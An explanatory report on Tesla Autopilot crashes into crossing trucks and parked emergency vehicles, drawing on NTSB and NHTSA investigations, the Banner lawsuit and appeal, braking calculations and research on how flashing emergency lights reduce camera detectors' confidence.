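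In 2017 the NTSB had asked six manufacturers to restrict where their Level 2 systems would work and to monitor drivers better. Five replied with plans that the board considered acceptable. Tesla never officially responded. It sent investigators a diagram of its new warning intervals, which included a lockout for drivers who collected too many alerts, but the diagram did not address where drivers could use Autopilot. The NTSB noted that Level 2 systems could already determine a car's location and the type of road it was on, so Tesla could have restricted where Autopilot worked without solving the detection problem.

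In October 2021, the board's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, wrote to Musk to ask again. He had not replied by December 2023, according to an Associated Press article in Newsday (2023).

### The Banner lawsuit

Banner's widow, Kim, sued Tesla on behalf of his estate in a Florida state court, alleging negligence and a defective product. In sworn testimony for the case, Tesla engineer Chris Payne said in 2021 that the company knew drivers might meet cross traffic but had not designed Autopilot to detect it. His colleague Nicklas Gustafsson gave a similar account. Bloomberg's *Tesla Failed to Fix Autopilot After Fatal Crash, Engineers Say* (2023) reports, based on the testimony, that Tesla made no changes to account for crossing traffic between the Williston and Delray Beach crashes. Version 8 had changed how the cars used radar in general, so the engineers' account doesn't necessarily contradict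 Tesla's claim that it improved detection after Williston.

The estate then asked the court for permission to seek punitive damages, which punish a defendant for extreme misconduct. Judge Reid Scott granted it on 17 November 2023. He wrote that a jury could reasonably conclude that Tesla, through its chief executive and engineers, was "acutely aware" that Autopilot failed to detect cross traffic. Claims Journal's *Judge Finds Evidence that Tesla, Musk Knew About Autopilot Defect* (2023) reports that he called the crash "eerily similar" to the one that killed Joshua Brown at Williston. He also cited a 2016 marketing video in which a Tesla appeared to drive itself, with no notice that the technology was not yet on sale.

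Scott gave three grounds for his ruling:

- Tesla had neither fixed the cross-traffic problem nor warned of it adequately, and had misrepresented the technology in its advertising.
- It had not restricted Autopilot to limited-access highways.
- It had monitored drivers through the steering wheel when it could have used a camera.

Tesla appealed, arguing that Banner understood the system and had received repeated warnings. He was a software engineer who rebuilt cars, and he had chosen not to buy the package that promised full self-driving later. Before first using Autosteer, he had to accept an on-screen message that the feature was for highways with a centre divider, clear lane markings and no cross traffic. US 441 had a divider but also had cross traffic, as Banner would have known from driving it every day.

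Tesla won its appeal on 26 February 2025. In *Tesla, Inc., A/K/A Tesla Florida, Inc. v. Kim Banner* (2025), three judges of Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal held that Florida allows punitive damages for negligence only when the conduct is as bad as criminal manslaughter, so even gross negligence is not enough. They found no evidence that Tesla knew, or should have known, that its driver-assistance features were likely to cause death or serious injury. The features were "state-of-the-art", complied with industry and regulatory standards, and came with warnings. The court added that Tesla could not be liable for failing to provide technology it had not advertised and that did not exist.

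That last argument works well for the detection of crossing vehicles, because NHTSA found no carmaker that had designed emergency braking for them when it surveyed the industry after Williston. It works less well for Scott's other two grounds, because Tesla's software was already using map data to set speed limits for Autopilot in 2016, and Cadillac had a camera that tracked the driver's head. The opinion lists both grounds but does not discuss either separately.

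The appeal decided only whether the estate could seek punitive damages. The estate's claim for compensation could still have gone to trial, but Tesla settled first, so no jury ruled on whether Autopilot was defective on a road like US 441. The two sides disclosed the settlement in a court filing on 7 July 2025 and kept the terms confidential (Insurance Journal, 2025).

A jury in Miami did consider a similar question that summer, over another 2019 crash in Florida. The driver of a Tesla on Autopilot was looking for a dropped phone when the car ran through a junction and hit an SUV. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that the federal court let the jury decide whether allowing drivers to switch on Autopilot on roads it could not handle was a design defect. The jury put most of the blame on the driver, but it held Tesla responsible for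 a third of the $129 million in compensation and added $200 million in punitive damages, according to DW. The award was still under appeal in July 2026, when the Washington Legal Foundation, an advocacy group, asked the federal appeals court to reverse it as contrary to Florida law.

### Warrenton, 2023

A third driver died the same way on 19 July 2023. Pablo Teodoro III, a 57-year-old bakery owner from Virginia, was driving a 2023 Model Y on US 29 in Opal, near Warrenton, when a tractor-trailer pulled out of a truck stop. Northern Virginia Magazine's *Safety Regulators Looking Into Tesla Crash Where Warrenton Bakery Owner Died* (2023) reports that the car struck the side of the trailer and went underneath. The road has four lanes, a median, intersections and driveways, much like the roads at Williston and Delray Beach.

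The county sheriff's office obtained a search warrant for the car's data recorder and found that Autopilot was in use. The car was doing 70 mph in a 45 mph zone. Investigators concluded that Teodoro could have stopped if he had been driving at the limit. The sheriff's office then asked the prosecutor to drop the reckless driving charge against the truck driver, because under Virginia law a speeding driver gives up the right of way. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), a summary of the agency's wider Autopilot investigation, puts more emphasis on attention, concluding that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid the crash.

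Unlike the two earlier cars, this one seems to have detected the hazard. The sheriff's spokesman told the Associated Press that the system "was aware of something in the roadway" and was sending the driver messages. The brakes came on one second before impact, but he could not say whether Teodoro or the car had applied them. Even one second of braking at 1 g would have cut the speed by only about 22 mph.

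Tesla built this Model Y after dropping radar, so the car presumably relied on cameras alone and could brake without confirmation from a second sensor. That may explain why it gave a warning when the others did not. But the spokesman did not say how early the messages began, and NHTSA's summary does not mention them. If they began several seconds before the crash, the car had time to brake hard but did not. Messages only in the last second or two would mean detection was still too slow for a car travelling at 70 mph.

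### Crossing traffic in later tests

Other carmakers left this gap too. In 2022 the American motoring organisation AAA tested emergency braking on a Chevrolet Equinox, a Ford Explorer, a Honda CR-V and a Toyota RAV4. The target was a soft dummy car on a robotic platform, which testers could place in the same position for each run. AAA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Performance in the Context of Common Crash Scenarios* (2022) describes an intersection of two roads at right angles, with nothing to block the view.

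The cars avoided a stationary vehicle ahead in 17 of 20 runs at 30 mph, but in only six at 40 mph. In the intersection tests, they hit the target every time. MotorBiscuit's *AAA Tests Reveal Limitations of Automatic Emergency Braking Technology* gives the speeds as 30 mph when the target crossed at a right angle and 10 mph when the test car turned left in front of it. AAA reported that the systems neither alerted the driver nor slowed the car.

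The carmakers' research consortium had found the same results in 2011, as had NHTSA in 2016. They concern side-on and left-turn collisions, to which AAA's *Braking Bad* (2022) attributes 39.2 per cent of deaths in crashes between two passenger vehicles from 2016 to 2020, excluding cases where the striking car had first lost grip or left the road. The results also support the Florida appeal court's view that other manufacturers did not routinely offer emergency braking for crossing traffic in 2019.

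AAA did not test a Tesla, and its results are too old to show how cars on sale in 2026 perform. Its target was also easier to recognise than a truck. It was a dummy the size and shape of a small hatchback, 56 inches high, with bodywork close to the ground. The lower edge of the trailer at Delray Beach was 43 inches above the road, so a forward camera could see open road underneath it. A car that brakes for a crossing hatchback might still fail to detect a crossing trailer.

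## Culver City, 2018: a fire truck parked in the lane

On the morning of 22 January 2018, a 2014 Model S was heading south under Autopilot in the carpool lane of Interstate 405 in Culver City, California. Emergency crews were responding to a crash that had happened about 25 minutes earlier in the northbound lanes. A fire truck was parked diagonally across the carpool lane with its lights flashing, and a highway patrol car was on the shoulder. The vehicle ahead of the Tesla moved right to go around the truck. The Tesla stayed in the lane, sped up and hit the back of the truck at 31 mph. No one was in the truck, and the Tesla's driver reported no injuries.

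In its manual, Tesla advised against using Autopilot on roads like those the trucks had crossed at Williston and Delray Beach. Interstate 405 is a divided highway with no cross traffic, and Tesla told the NTSB that it considered such roads appropriate for Autopilot. The limits on road type that the NTSB had recommended after Williston would have made no difference here.

Early accounts overstated the Tesla's speed. Gray (2018), in *Tesla Model S on ‘Autopilot’ Crashes into Fire Engine*, repeated a tweet from the local firefighters' union that put it at 65 mph. The car's log recorded 30.9 mph. The lower speed helps explain why nobody was hurt, but it also makes the failure harder to excuse, because a car at that speed needs very little room to stop.

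### The last fifteen seconds

Tesla downloaded the log and gave it to the NTSB, whose brief reconstructs the approach.

| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 5 minutes | The driver sets the cruise speed to 80 mph |
| 3 minutes 41 seconds | From here on, the steering wheel sensor detects no hands |
| 15 to 8 seconds | The car speeds up from 9 to 18 mph, 30 to 46 feet behind a lead vehicle |
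| 7 to 4 seconds | The car holds 21 mph behind a different lead vehicle, and the gap shrinks from 148 to 108 feet |
| 4 to 3 seconds | The lead vehicle moves out of the lane to the right |
| Last 3 seconds | The car accelerates from 21 to 31 mph |
| 0.49 seconds | The system detects a stationary object and sounds the collision warning |
| 0 | Impact at 30.9 mph, with no braking or steering |

At these speeds, the fire truck was roughly 145 feet from the Tesla if the lead vehicle pulled out four seconds before impact, and roughly 115 feet away if it pulled out three seconds before. At TACC's braking limit of 0.5 g, a car stops from 21 mph in about 30 feet. The Tesla could have held its speed for two and a half seconds after the lead vehicle pulled out, then braked within that limit and stopped short of the truck.

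The Tesla accelerated because its set speed was 80 mph. The driver told investigators that he had set it to 65, the speed limit, but either setting would have made the car speed up from 21 mph. When the system detected the truck, the car was traveling at about 29 mph and was about 22 feet away. Braking at 1 g then would have reduced the impact speed to about 15 mph. Automatic emergency braking did not activate.

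The acceleration would also have made it harder for an attentive driver to stop in time. Suppose he had noticed the truck only when the lead vehicle pulled out, three seconds before impact, and needed 2.5 seconds to reach the brake. At a steady 21 mph, he would have had room to stop with moderate braking. With the car gaining speed, he would have been 22 feet from the truck at 29 mph, too close to stop even at the limit of the tyres' grip.

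### What the driver was doing

The 47-year-old driver was on his way to work in Los Angeles with a coffee and a bagel. He told investigators that he saw the vehicle ahead change lanes but never saw the fire truck. He had told a highway patrol officer that the radio distracted him. A witness travelling alongside thought he was looking down at a phone or another device in his left hand. Phone records showed no calls or texts in the minutes before the crash but could not show whether he was using an app.

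The driver could probably have seen the fire truck before the vehicle ahead of him moved out of the lane. He described that vehicle as a large SUV or a pickup, and it was 108 feet ahead of him just before it moved. If it was six feet tall and his eyes were four feet above the road, it would have hidden only about the bottom seven feet of the fire truck. Fire engines are usually around ten feet tall, and this one had flashing lights on its upper rear corners.

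Autopilot was on for 29 minutes of the 66-minute trip, and the steering wheel sensor detected the driver's hands for only 78 seconds of that time. He said he kept a light touch on the wheel with his hand resting on his knee. This doesn't necessarily contradict the sensor data. NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), its report on a later crash in Mountain View, cites Tesla's explanation that the sensor sometimes misses a light touch.

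In the 14 minutes before the crash, the car warned the driver four times to put his hands on the wheel, and one of those warnings escalated to a chime. It gave no such warning in the final 3 minutes 41 seconds, because the software allowed ten minutes without hands on the wheel at speeds between 8 and 25 mph. Tesla had cut that to two minutes by the time the NTSB published its brief in August 2019. Under the newer limit, a message would have appeared more than a minute and a half before the crash, and a touch on the wheel would have cleared it.

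Tesla mentioned its revised warning intervals when it responded to the board's findings. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2019), it also said that drivers using Autopilot "remain safer than those operating without assistance". Neither point concerns the car's acceleration towards the truck.

### The cut-out, step by step

Engineers call this a cut-out, in which the vehicle ahead changes lanes and reveals something stationary. In an article about the crash published by Carrier Management, Phil Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, called it "one of the hardest scenarios."

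Before the cut-out, TACC only has to follow one moving vehicle. An obstacle further ahead doesn't affect the car's speed, and the lead vehicle may be hiding it from the sensors. Following is safe while the lead vehicle stays in the lane, because if it stops for the obstacle, the car behind stops too. At Culver City the lead vehicle was slowing down. The shrinking gap implies that it averaged about 12 mph in the three seconds before it moved over. The Tesla held 21 mph, probably because it was still more than three seconds behind.

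Once the lead vehicle leaves the lane, TACC has nothing to follow, so it returns to the speed the Tesla's driver set. This is usually the right response, since most drivers leave a lane to overtake or exit. But a driver may also leave to avoid an obstacle, and unless the sensors detect it, TACC treats the lane as clear.

A person might take it as a warning when the car ahead suddenly changes lanes. The Culver City driver liked to use Autopilot in carpool lanes because other cars don't usually change lanes there, so this lane change was a fairly strong clue that something was wrong. Nothing in the NTSB's description of TACC suggests that the software used such clues.

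### Objects that have never moved

The fire truck would have produced a radar return much like that of a sign or a bridge, and the first adaptive cruise controls ignored all stationary objects. A system that follows traffic down to a standstill can't ignore them all, because it must respond to a car stopped at the back of a queue.

Software can distinguish stopped vehicles from roadside clutter by linking successive radar readings into a track, which records how an object has moved since the radar first detected it. If a car ahead slows from 20 mph to a stop, its track shows that it was moving earlier, so the software can keep treating it as a vehicle. A truck that parked before the radar detected it has no record of movement. The software may discount it as clutter until there is better evidence, such as the camera recognizing it. Designers accepted this to limit phantom braking.

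A cut-out is the worst case for this method. The system has been tracking a vehicle ahead with a clear history of movement. That vehicle then leaves the lane and exposes an object that has never moved while the sensors could detect it. The object may also be quite close by then, which leaves little time to collect more evidence.

Tesla has not published the rule its software followed, so the explanation is an inference for this car. It fits the log, which shows that the car drove towards the truck for at least two and a half seconds before detecting it.

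The camera may have been equally at fault. This was an early Autopilot car, whose camera system was trained to recognise vehicles from behind, and it would have captured a corner and part of one side of the diagonally parked fire truck. Investigators had no camera data, so they could not tell which sensor was late to detect the truck.

A similar Model S had handled most of NHTSA's rear-end track tests in 2016, but those tests are weak evidence of how it would respond to a stationary vehicle that appears suddenly at an odd angle. Euro NCAP, the European car safety programme, included cut-outs in a preliminary evaluation of adaptive cruise control in 2018. Its tests that year covered ten models, including the Model S. The NTSB reports that several models performed inadequately in tests with stationary vehicles, which were difficult even without a cut-out. No validated standard test included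 the cut-out at the time, so a car could earn a good rating without being tested on one.

The owner's manual warned that TACC "may not brake/decelerate for stationary vehicles", especially above 50 mph when the vehicle ahead moves out of the way and reveals one. The driver had received a manual when he bought the car but hadn't read it. Even if he had, he might have thought he was fairly safe at 21 mph, since the warning emphasized much higher speeds.

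### The same scene at 65 mph

The Culver City car had plenty of room because traffic was slow. On an open freeway, a cut-out can leave very little room. Suppose a car is following another at 65 mph, and the leader swerves away when the follower is two seconds from a parked truck. At TACC's closest following distance, about 0.9 seconds, the leader would be roughly one second from the truck, which is late but still enough time for its driver to steer past.

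At 65 mph, the following car covers 95 feet per second, so it has 191 feet left. It needs 141 feet to stop at 1 g, or 176 feet at 0.8 g. If the car brakes fully as soon as the leader moves, it stops with 15 to 50 feet to spare. TACC's limit of 0.5 g is not enough, because stopping at that rate takes 282 feet.

In practice, detecting the truck and applying the brakes takes time. If it takes *t* seconds, the car has *d* = 191 − 95*t* feet left when braking begins. If the car can't stop in that distance, it hits the truck at a speed of √(*v*² − 2*ad*), where *v* is its initial speed and *a* is the braking rate.

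| Delay before braking | Distance left | Impact speed at 1 g | At 0.8 g | At 0.5 g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 feet | Stops | Stops | 37 mph |
| 0.5 seconds | 143 feet | Just stops | 28 mph | 46 mph |
| 1 second | 95 feet | 37 mph | 44 mph | 53 mph |
| 1.5 seconds | 48 feet | 53 mph | 56 mph | 59 mph |
| 2 seconds or more | None | 65 mph | 65 mph | 65 mph |

Even with the hardest braking, half a second of delay uses up almost the entire margin. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react hits the truck at more than 50 mph. In Culver City, the system took at least two and a half seconds to detect the fire truck after the lead vehicle began to leave the lane. With the same delay at 65 mph, the car would hit the truck at full speed before giving any warning, and at an even higher speed if the driver had chosen a higher set speed.

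Cruise control alone could not have prevented this crash, since braking at 0.5 g with no delay would still have ended in a 37 mph impact. The car would have needed automatic emergency braking, which brakes harder but, on Tesla's early cars, could not activate until the camera and radar readings agreed. A longer following distance would also have helped by leaving the car further from the truck when the lead vehicle swerved, and it might have given the driver a better view of the road.

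### The probable cause

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was that the driver did not respond to the fire truck, because he was inattentive and relied too much on the car's driver assistance. It also cited Autopilot's design, which let him disengage from driving, and his use of the system in ways that went against Tesla's guidance.

The board included the design in the probable cause at Culver City, after calling it a contributing factor at Williston, perhaps because this crash involved no truck driver who had failed to give way. The board discussed the late detection but left it out of the probable cause. This omits the most striking fact in the log, that the car sped up when it had room to stop by itself, though the omission is understandable because the driver of a Level 2 car is responsible for noticing what the sensors miss.

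### Mountain View

Two months later, on 23 March 2018, cruise control accelerated another Tesla into an obstacle, and this time the driver died. A 2017 Model X was following a car at about 64 mph on US-101 in Mountain View, California, when Autosteer steered left into the gore, the paved triangle between the main lanes and an exit ramp. The car ahead stayed in its lane, so TACC had nothing to follow and began to accelerate from 62 mph towards its set speed of 75. The Tesla was then 375 feet from a crash attenuator, a collapsible cushion that shields the end of a concrete barrier. Even braking at 0.5 g, it could have stopped in about 256 feet. It hit the attenuator at 71 mph without warning or braking because, the NTSB found, Tesla had not designed its collision avoidance systems to detect such an object. The driver, a 38-year-old software engineer, had a game open on his phone and did not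 brake or steer. An earlier crash had already crushed the attenuator, and the board concluded that he would most likely have survived if the state had repaired it promptly. In its probable cause, the board listed first Autopilot steering the car into the gore, then the driver's distraction and overreliance on Autopilot.

In June 2018, Tesla released Drivable Space, an Autopilot feature that could brake for certain unknown objects. It used the cameras to find where the clear road ended, and if the car approached that boundary, it sounded a chime and braked as hard as it could. The warning could come up to 2.5 seconds before impact. Because the feature was separate from automatic emergency braking, it did not need confirmation from the radar.

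At 65 mph, a car covers 238 feet in 2.5 seconds, more than it needs for an emergency stop on a dry road. But Tesla intended the feature mainly to warn drivers and make crashes less severe. The cameras also still had to recognise that something was blocking the road, which may be especially difficult with a high trailer. Jeremy Banner's Model 3 had presumably received the update by the following March, but it gave no warning at Delray Beach.

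In 2020, the NTSB reviewed its four Tesla investigations and noted that none of the cars had faced the kind of vehicle used in standard tests. The board recommended that NHTSA extend its tests of collision avoidance systems to crossing vehicles, roadside safety equipment and other common obstacles.

### Norwalk and Cloverdale

Two more Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles in December 2019. Early on 7 December, a Jeep had broken down in the left centre lane of Interstate 95 in Norwalk, Connecticut, and two state troopers had stopped behind it with their emergency lights on to wait for a tow truck. CBS New York's *Tesla Driver Says Vehicle Was On Autopilot* (2019) reports that they had also set out flares to guide traffic around the scene.

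A 2018 Model 3 rear-ended a police car and then hit a Jeep. The trooper was outside his car at the time, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla on Autopilot Rear-Ends Parked Police Car in Connecticut* (2019). The Tesla's driver said that Autopilot was on and that he had turned round to check on his dog in the back seat. He heard warnings from the car only right before the crash. Insurance Journal's *Tesla Driver Who Hit Two Cars in Connecticut Says He Used Autopilot* (2019) reports that nobody was seriously injured and that police issued the driver a summons for reckless driving and reckless endangerment.

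Three weeks later, on the morning of Sunday 29 December, a fire engine was parked across the passing lane of Interstate 70 at Cloverdale, Indiana, after an earlier crash. Transport Topics' *NHTSA Probing Fatal Crash of Tesla, Fire Truck in Indiana* says its emergency lights were flashing. A 2019 Model 3 hit it from behind. Jenna Monet, a 23-year-old passenger, died, and her husband Derrick, who was driving, was seriously injured. Firefighters at the scene said he never braked, according to Banner Graphic's *Fatal Tesla crash into fire truck was one year ago today* (2020).

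Accounts of these two crashes do not mention a lead vehicle moving out of the way. If there was none, both cars hit a stationary vehicle despite a clear approach, so the cut-out in Culver City would have made the problem worse but not been necessary for it. Both cars also had newer cameras and computers than the Culver City car. Neither crash has a public log like Culver City's, so it is impossible to say when either system first detected the vehicle ahead.

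It is also less certain that Autopilot was on at Cloverdale. Derrick Monet told police he often used it but could not remember whether he had it on that morning. The main evidence comes from NHTSA's later investigation of crashes at emergency scenes, which included this one. A newspaper story reprinted by the AI Incident Database says every Tesla in those crashes was using either Autopilot or TACC. If only TACC was on, Monet was steering himself.

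## Emergency scenes at night and the effect of flashing lights

The crashes at Culver City, Norwalk and Cloverdale were among eleven that led NHTSA to open a new investigation in August 2021. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021) lists all eleven by date and place. In each, a Tesla using Autopilot or TACC ran into a scene where police, fire or other emergency crews were working. The crashes injured 17 people and killed one. Most happened after dark, at scenes marked with flashing lights, flares, road cones or an illuminated arrow board.

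There are good reasons to think emergency scenes were harder for Autopilot than other stopped traffic, but NHTSA's list of crashes can't establish this. The agency selected the crashes because they involved emergency crews, and regulators are also more likely to hear about a crash into a police car than one into a broken-down van.

Two weeks after opening the investigation, NHTSA (2021) asked Tesla how its cars detected flashing lights, flares, cones, reflective vests and vehicles in the "fend-off" position, and how low light affected detection. A fire truck in the fend-off position stands at an angle across the lane to shield the people working beyond it. The camera on an approaching car then captures a corner and a side, as at Culver City, instead of the familiar rear. If the truck covers only part of the lane, the software must also determine whether it is in the car's path.

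Cones and flares mark where drivers should leave the lane, but Autosteer follows the painted lines, which still run straight into the closure. Darkness hides much of a parked vehicle's outline, so the camera can see little more than the vehicle's lights and reflective markings.

By June 2022, NHTSA had sixteen such crashes to study, all on controlled-access highways. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) reports that, where video was available, a driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact. At 65 mph, a car covers about 760 feet in that time. Forward collision warning sounded in most of the crashes, but only immediately before impact, and automatic emergency braking acted in about half. So unlike the car at Williston, most of these cars detected something ahead, but much later than a driver could have.

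### Montgomery County, 2021

At about 1:15 a.m. on 27 February 2021, police were searching a vehicle they had stopped in the right-hand lane of the Eastex Freeway in Montgomery County, Texas. Two police Chevrolet Tahoes blocked the scene with their lights flashing. A 2019 Model X on Autopilot hit the Tahoes and pushed them into the officers and a person they had detained. Five officers were hurt.

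The officers sued Tesla and the restaurant that they said had served the driver too much alcohol. In *Plaintiffs' Original Petition* (2021), they put the car's speed at about 70 mph and alleged that it never applied automatic emergency braking. The Wall Street Journal later obtained the car's video and part of its log, and reported an impact speed of 54 mph. The log is better evidence than an estimate in a lawsuit. Tesla denied the officers' claims and blamed the driver.

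Police reports describe the driver as intoxicated. He switched on Autopilot about four minutes into the trip, at 64 mph, and the car then issued 150 warnings to put his hands on the wheel. He complied each time, so Autopilot stayed on. The Journal describes a 45-minute drive, while Autoblog (2023) says the warnings came within 34 minutes, so he received one every 14 to 18 seconds on average. The system worked as Tesla had designed it, but it checked for hands on the wheel and could not recognise a drunk driver.

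The car first approached emergency vehicles at the side of the road, which Autopilot did not treat as obstacles because they were outside its lane. The video shows police cars blocking the lane ahead seconds later. According to the Journal, the log first shows the car recognising something in its path "2.5 seconds and 37 yards" before the crash. Autopilot then tried to slow the car and disengaged.

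Those two figures are inconsistent. At 54 mph, a car covers 37 yards in 1.4 seconds and 66 yards in 2.5 seconds. Stopping from that speed takes about 65 yards at 0.5 g, TACC's braking limit on earlier cars. Cruise control alone could therefore just about have stopped the Model X with 2.5 seconds' notice, but stopping within 37 yards would have required full emergency braking almost immediately.

The shorter distance seems more likely. If the car was still travelling at its original set speed of 64 mph, braking at 0.5 g would have slowed it to 54 mph in about 0.9 seconds. With a short delay before braking, that would have taken roughly 37 yards.

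Earlier in the same drive, the system had recognised one vehicle about 120 yards ahead and another merging 70 yards ahead. This suggests that something about the police stop made detection harder, though not necessarily the lights. The radar could help detect the merging vehicle because it was moving, but the police cars were stationary, so the system had to rely mainly on its cameras. Experts who reviewed the video for the Journal thought the flashing lights had produced a hazy image that the software probably did not recognise as a stopped vehicle.

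### Experiments with flashing lights

Researchers at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel, the University of California, Irvine, and Fujitsu tested that idea in *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025). They measured how emergency lights affect object detectors, the programs that find and label things in camera images. A detector gives each object a confidence score between 0 and 1. A driver-assistance system normally acts only on objects that score above a set threshold, so a parked car that scores below it goes undetected.

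The researchers filmed with the cameras of seven commercial products. Two were cars with Level 2 systems, a 2023 Tesla Model 3 and a model from an unnamed "manufacturer C". The other five were inexpensive add-on devices with functions such as lane or collision warnings. The researchers then ran four widely used open-source detectors on the footage: YOLO, SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN.

In one test, the Model 3's front camera filmed a white Honda Civic for 30 seconds, with red and blue roof lights switched on halfway through. The detectors' confidence stayed above 0.9 while the lights were off. It fluctuated once the lights were on, falling below 0.4 in three of the detectors. In another recording from the Tesla's camera, SSD's score for the car was 0.98 in a frame with the lights off and 0.03 in a frame with them on.

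The detector's confidence scores rose and fell in time with the flashing lights. With one set of blue lights, they did so about 1.3 times a second, the same frequency a light sensor measured from those lights. The researchers concluded that flare from each flash changed the car's colours in the image. Tracking software, which links detections from one frame to the next, did not make up for the drops in confidence.

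The effect varied considerably with the equipment. With the blue lights, Faster R-CNN still detected the car with a confidence of at least 0.9 in 90 per cent of frames. With a red and blue set, about a fifth of its confidence scores were below 0.4. The effect also varied with ambient light. In a test with a phone camera five metres from the car, Faster R-CNN's lowest score was 0.95 in bright daylight and 0.59 in complete darkness.

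Flare may therefore plausibly have contributed to the Montgomery County crash, but it is a poor explanation for the Culver City and Cloverdale crashes, which happened in the morning. Flare alone also doesn't explain why a car would miss a vehicle throughout its approach, since the scores recovered between flashes. With lights flashing 1.3 times a second, a car travelling at 54 mph covers about 61 feet per cycle and should get several good frames each time. The dips would do more harm if the software required steady detection before braking. Tesla's statement that its cameras did not "consistently" detect the truck at Delray Beach suggests that steadiness mattered, but the company has not published what the software requires.

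The experiments also covered only short distances, from 3 to 30 metres, and the detectors' confidence was highest at about 10 metres. A car at 54 mph covers 30 metres in about 1.2 seconds, so a system that first detects a police car at that range has almost no time left. Detection at 60 to 100 metres matters more on a highway, but the experiments did not test it.

The researchers did no driving tests with a Tesla and had no access to Tesla's detection software. They tested Tesla's camera with detectors developed by others, and they acknowledge that their findings may not apply to the Tesla crashes. When they sent their results to Tesla, the company replied that "adversarial modifications to the environment" fell outside its programme of rewards for reporting security flaws. The reply missed much of the point, because the main danger the researchers described was an ordinary police car with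 its lights on. NHTSA told them it was aware of some driver-assistance systems that had not responded appropriately to flashing emergency lights.

Feldman and colleagues also developed a remedy, which they called Caracetamol. It runs two detectors on every frame:

- The original detector receives the untouched image, so that the system keeps everything it would normally have found.
- A second copy, retrained on night images with artificial flashes added, receives a version from which another neural network has removed the flare.

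The system then combines the two sets of detections. The evaluation used real YouTube videos of emergency vehicles to compare the standard detectors with retrained ones working on the cleaned images.

| Detector | Average confidence | Lowest confidence | Share of scores above 0.5 | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.50 to 0.71 | 0.18 to 0.59 | 51% to 100% | 24% to 7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.63 to 0.81 | 0.21 to 0.45 | 71% to 95% | 28% to 61% |
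| SSD | 0.49 to 0.56 | 0.20 to 0.23 | 47% to 56% | 23% to 21% |

For YOLOv3, the remedy recovered every detection at a threshold of 0.5 but left fewer than before at 0.8. For Faster R-CNN, retraining alone raised the average to 0.80, so removing the flare added very little. That is encouraging for carmakers, because retraining does not slow the detector, while removing the flare took another four or five milliseconds per frame on the researchers' graphics processors. The evaluation measured detection confidence for real vehicles and did not report false alarms, which might increase with a more sensitive detector.

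### The September 2021 update

Tesla had already tried another approach, treating the flashing lights as a signal. In September 2021, weeks after NHTSA opened its investigation, Tesla began sending out software version 2021.24.12. The release notes did not mention emergency vehicles, but InsideEVs reproduced a new passage that owners had found in the manual for the Model 3 and Model Y.

If the car detected an emergency vehicle's lights while using Autosteer at night on a high-speed road, it would slow down, sound a chime, display a message and remind the driver to keep hands on the wheel. It would resume its cruising speed once it passed the lights or no longer detected them, or when the driver tapped the accelerator. Teslarati reported on an example of the feature working that an owner soon posted, in which the screen displayed "Autopilot speed limited for emergency lights".

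Slowing for flashing lights avoided part of the detection problem. The lights are easy to see at night even when the vehicle beneath them is not, and the car did not need to determine whether that vehicle was in its lane before slowing. A lower speed and a chime would also give an inattentive driver more time to react. But the manual described only slowing, not stopping or steering around anything. According to the manual, the car would also speed up again if it stopped detecting the lights as it approached.

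Jalopnik pointed out at the time that the feature also had gaps in coverage. It would not have worked in the daytime crashes at Culver City and Cloverdale, for drivers using TACC without Autosteer, or at scenes marked only with cones.

On 12 October 2021, NHTSA (2021) wrote to Tesla about what it called the "Emergency Light Detection Update". Under federal law, a manufacturer must notify the agency within five working days of when it knows, or should know, of a safety defect. NHTSA told Tesla that this duty also applies when a company fixes the defect with an over-the-air update.

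NHTSA then asked Tesla whether it intended to file a recall and, if not, on what technical or legal grounds it was declining. The Los Angeles Times headline *U.S. asks Tesla why it failed to file recall notices* (2021) simplified this by implying that the agency had already decided a recall was due, though Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, told Transport Topics that NHTSA clearly wanted one.

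In the same letter, NHTSA asked Tesla to list the incidents that had motivated the update and to assess whether the update would have changed the timing or outcome of each crash under investigation. These questions put Tesla in a difficult position, because saying the update would have prevented some of the crashes would strengthen the case that the earlier software had a defect, while saying it would have made no difference would concede that the update did little for the problem. The recall Tesla eventually filed in December 2023 concerned Autopilot's controls for keeping drivers engaged, not its detection of emergency lights.

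Crashes at emergency and roadwork scenes continued after the update, but there is little evidence of how well it worked. NHTSA's 2022 list includes a crash in Desert Center, California, in January 2022, four months after the release. The agency does not give the car's model, the time of day or the software version, and it groups the crash with others that involved either emergency vehicles or crash attenuator trucks, which protect road crews. Without those details, readers cannot tell whether the feature failed or was never active. NHTSA later reviewed crashes up to August 2023 but did not count those at emergency scenes separately.

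### Walnut Creek, 2023

A fatal crash in Walnut Creek, California, resembles a failure of the update but may not have been one. At about 4 a.m. on 18 February 2023, a ladder truck was parked diagonally across lanes of Interstate 680 with its emergency lights on, protecting the scene of an earlier crash. A Model S on Autopilot hit it at about 70 mph. The driver, 31-year-old Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, died, and his brother Caleb, in the passenger seat, was seriously injured.

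The crash happened at night on a freeway, with lights flashing, which were the conditions the manual described. But the car probably never had the new feature. Electrek's *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* identifies it as a 2014 Model S, as does Carscoops, though NBC10 Boston called it a 2021 model. A car from 2014 had the first generation of Autopilot hardware, and the manual had described the feature only for the Model 3 and Model Y. NHTSA had already asked Tesla, in its October 2021 letter, to explain why some vehicles could not accept the update.

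Mendoza's family sued in October 2024, and Tesla moved the case to federal court. The family claimed that he had believed the car could drive itself because of what Tesla and Musk had said about it. According to Carscoops, Tesla answered that he had not used the system properly. Data from the car reportedly showed contact with the steering wheel before the crash. NHTSA had found that in eleven of the sixteen emergency-scene crashes it examined, the drivers also had their hands on the wheel, but none of them took evasive action between two and five seconds before impact.

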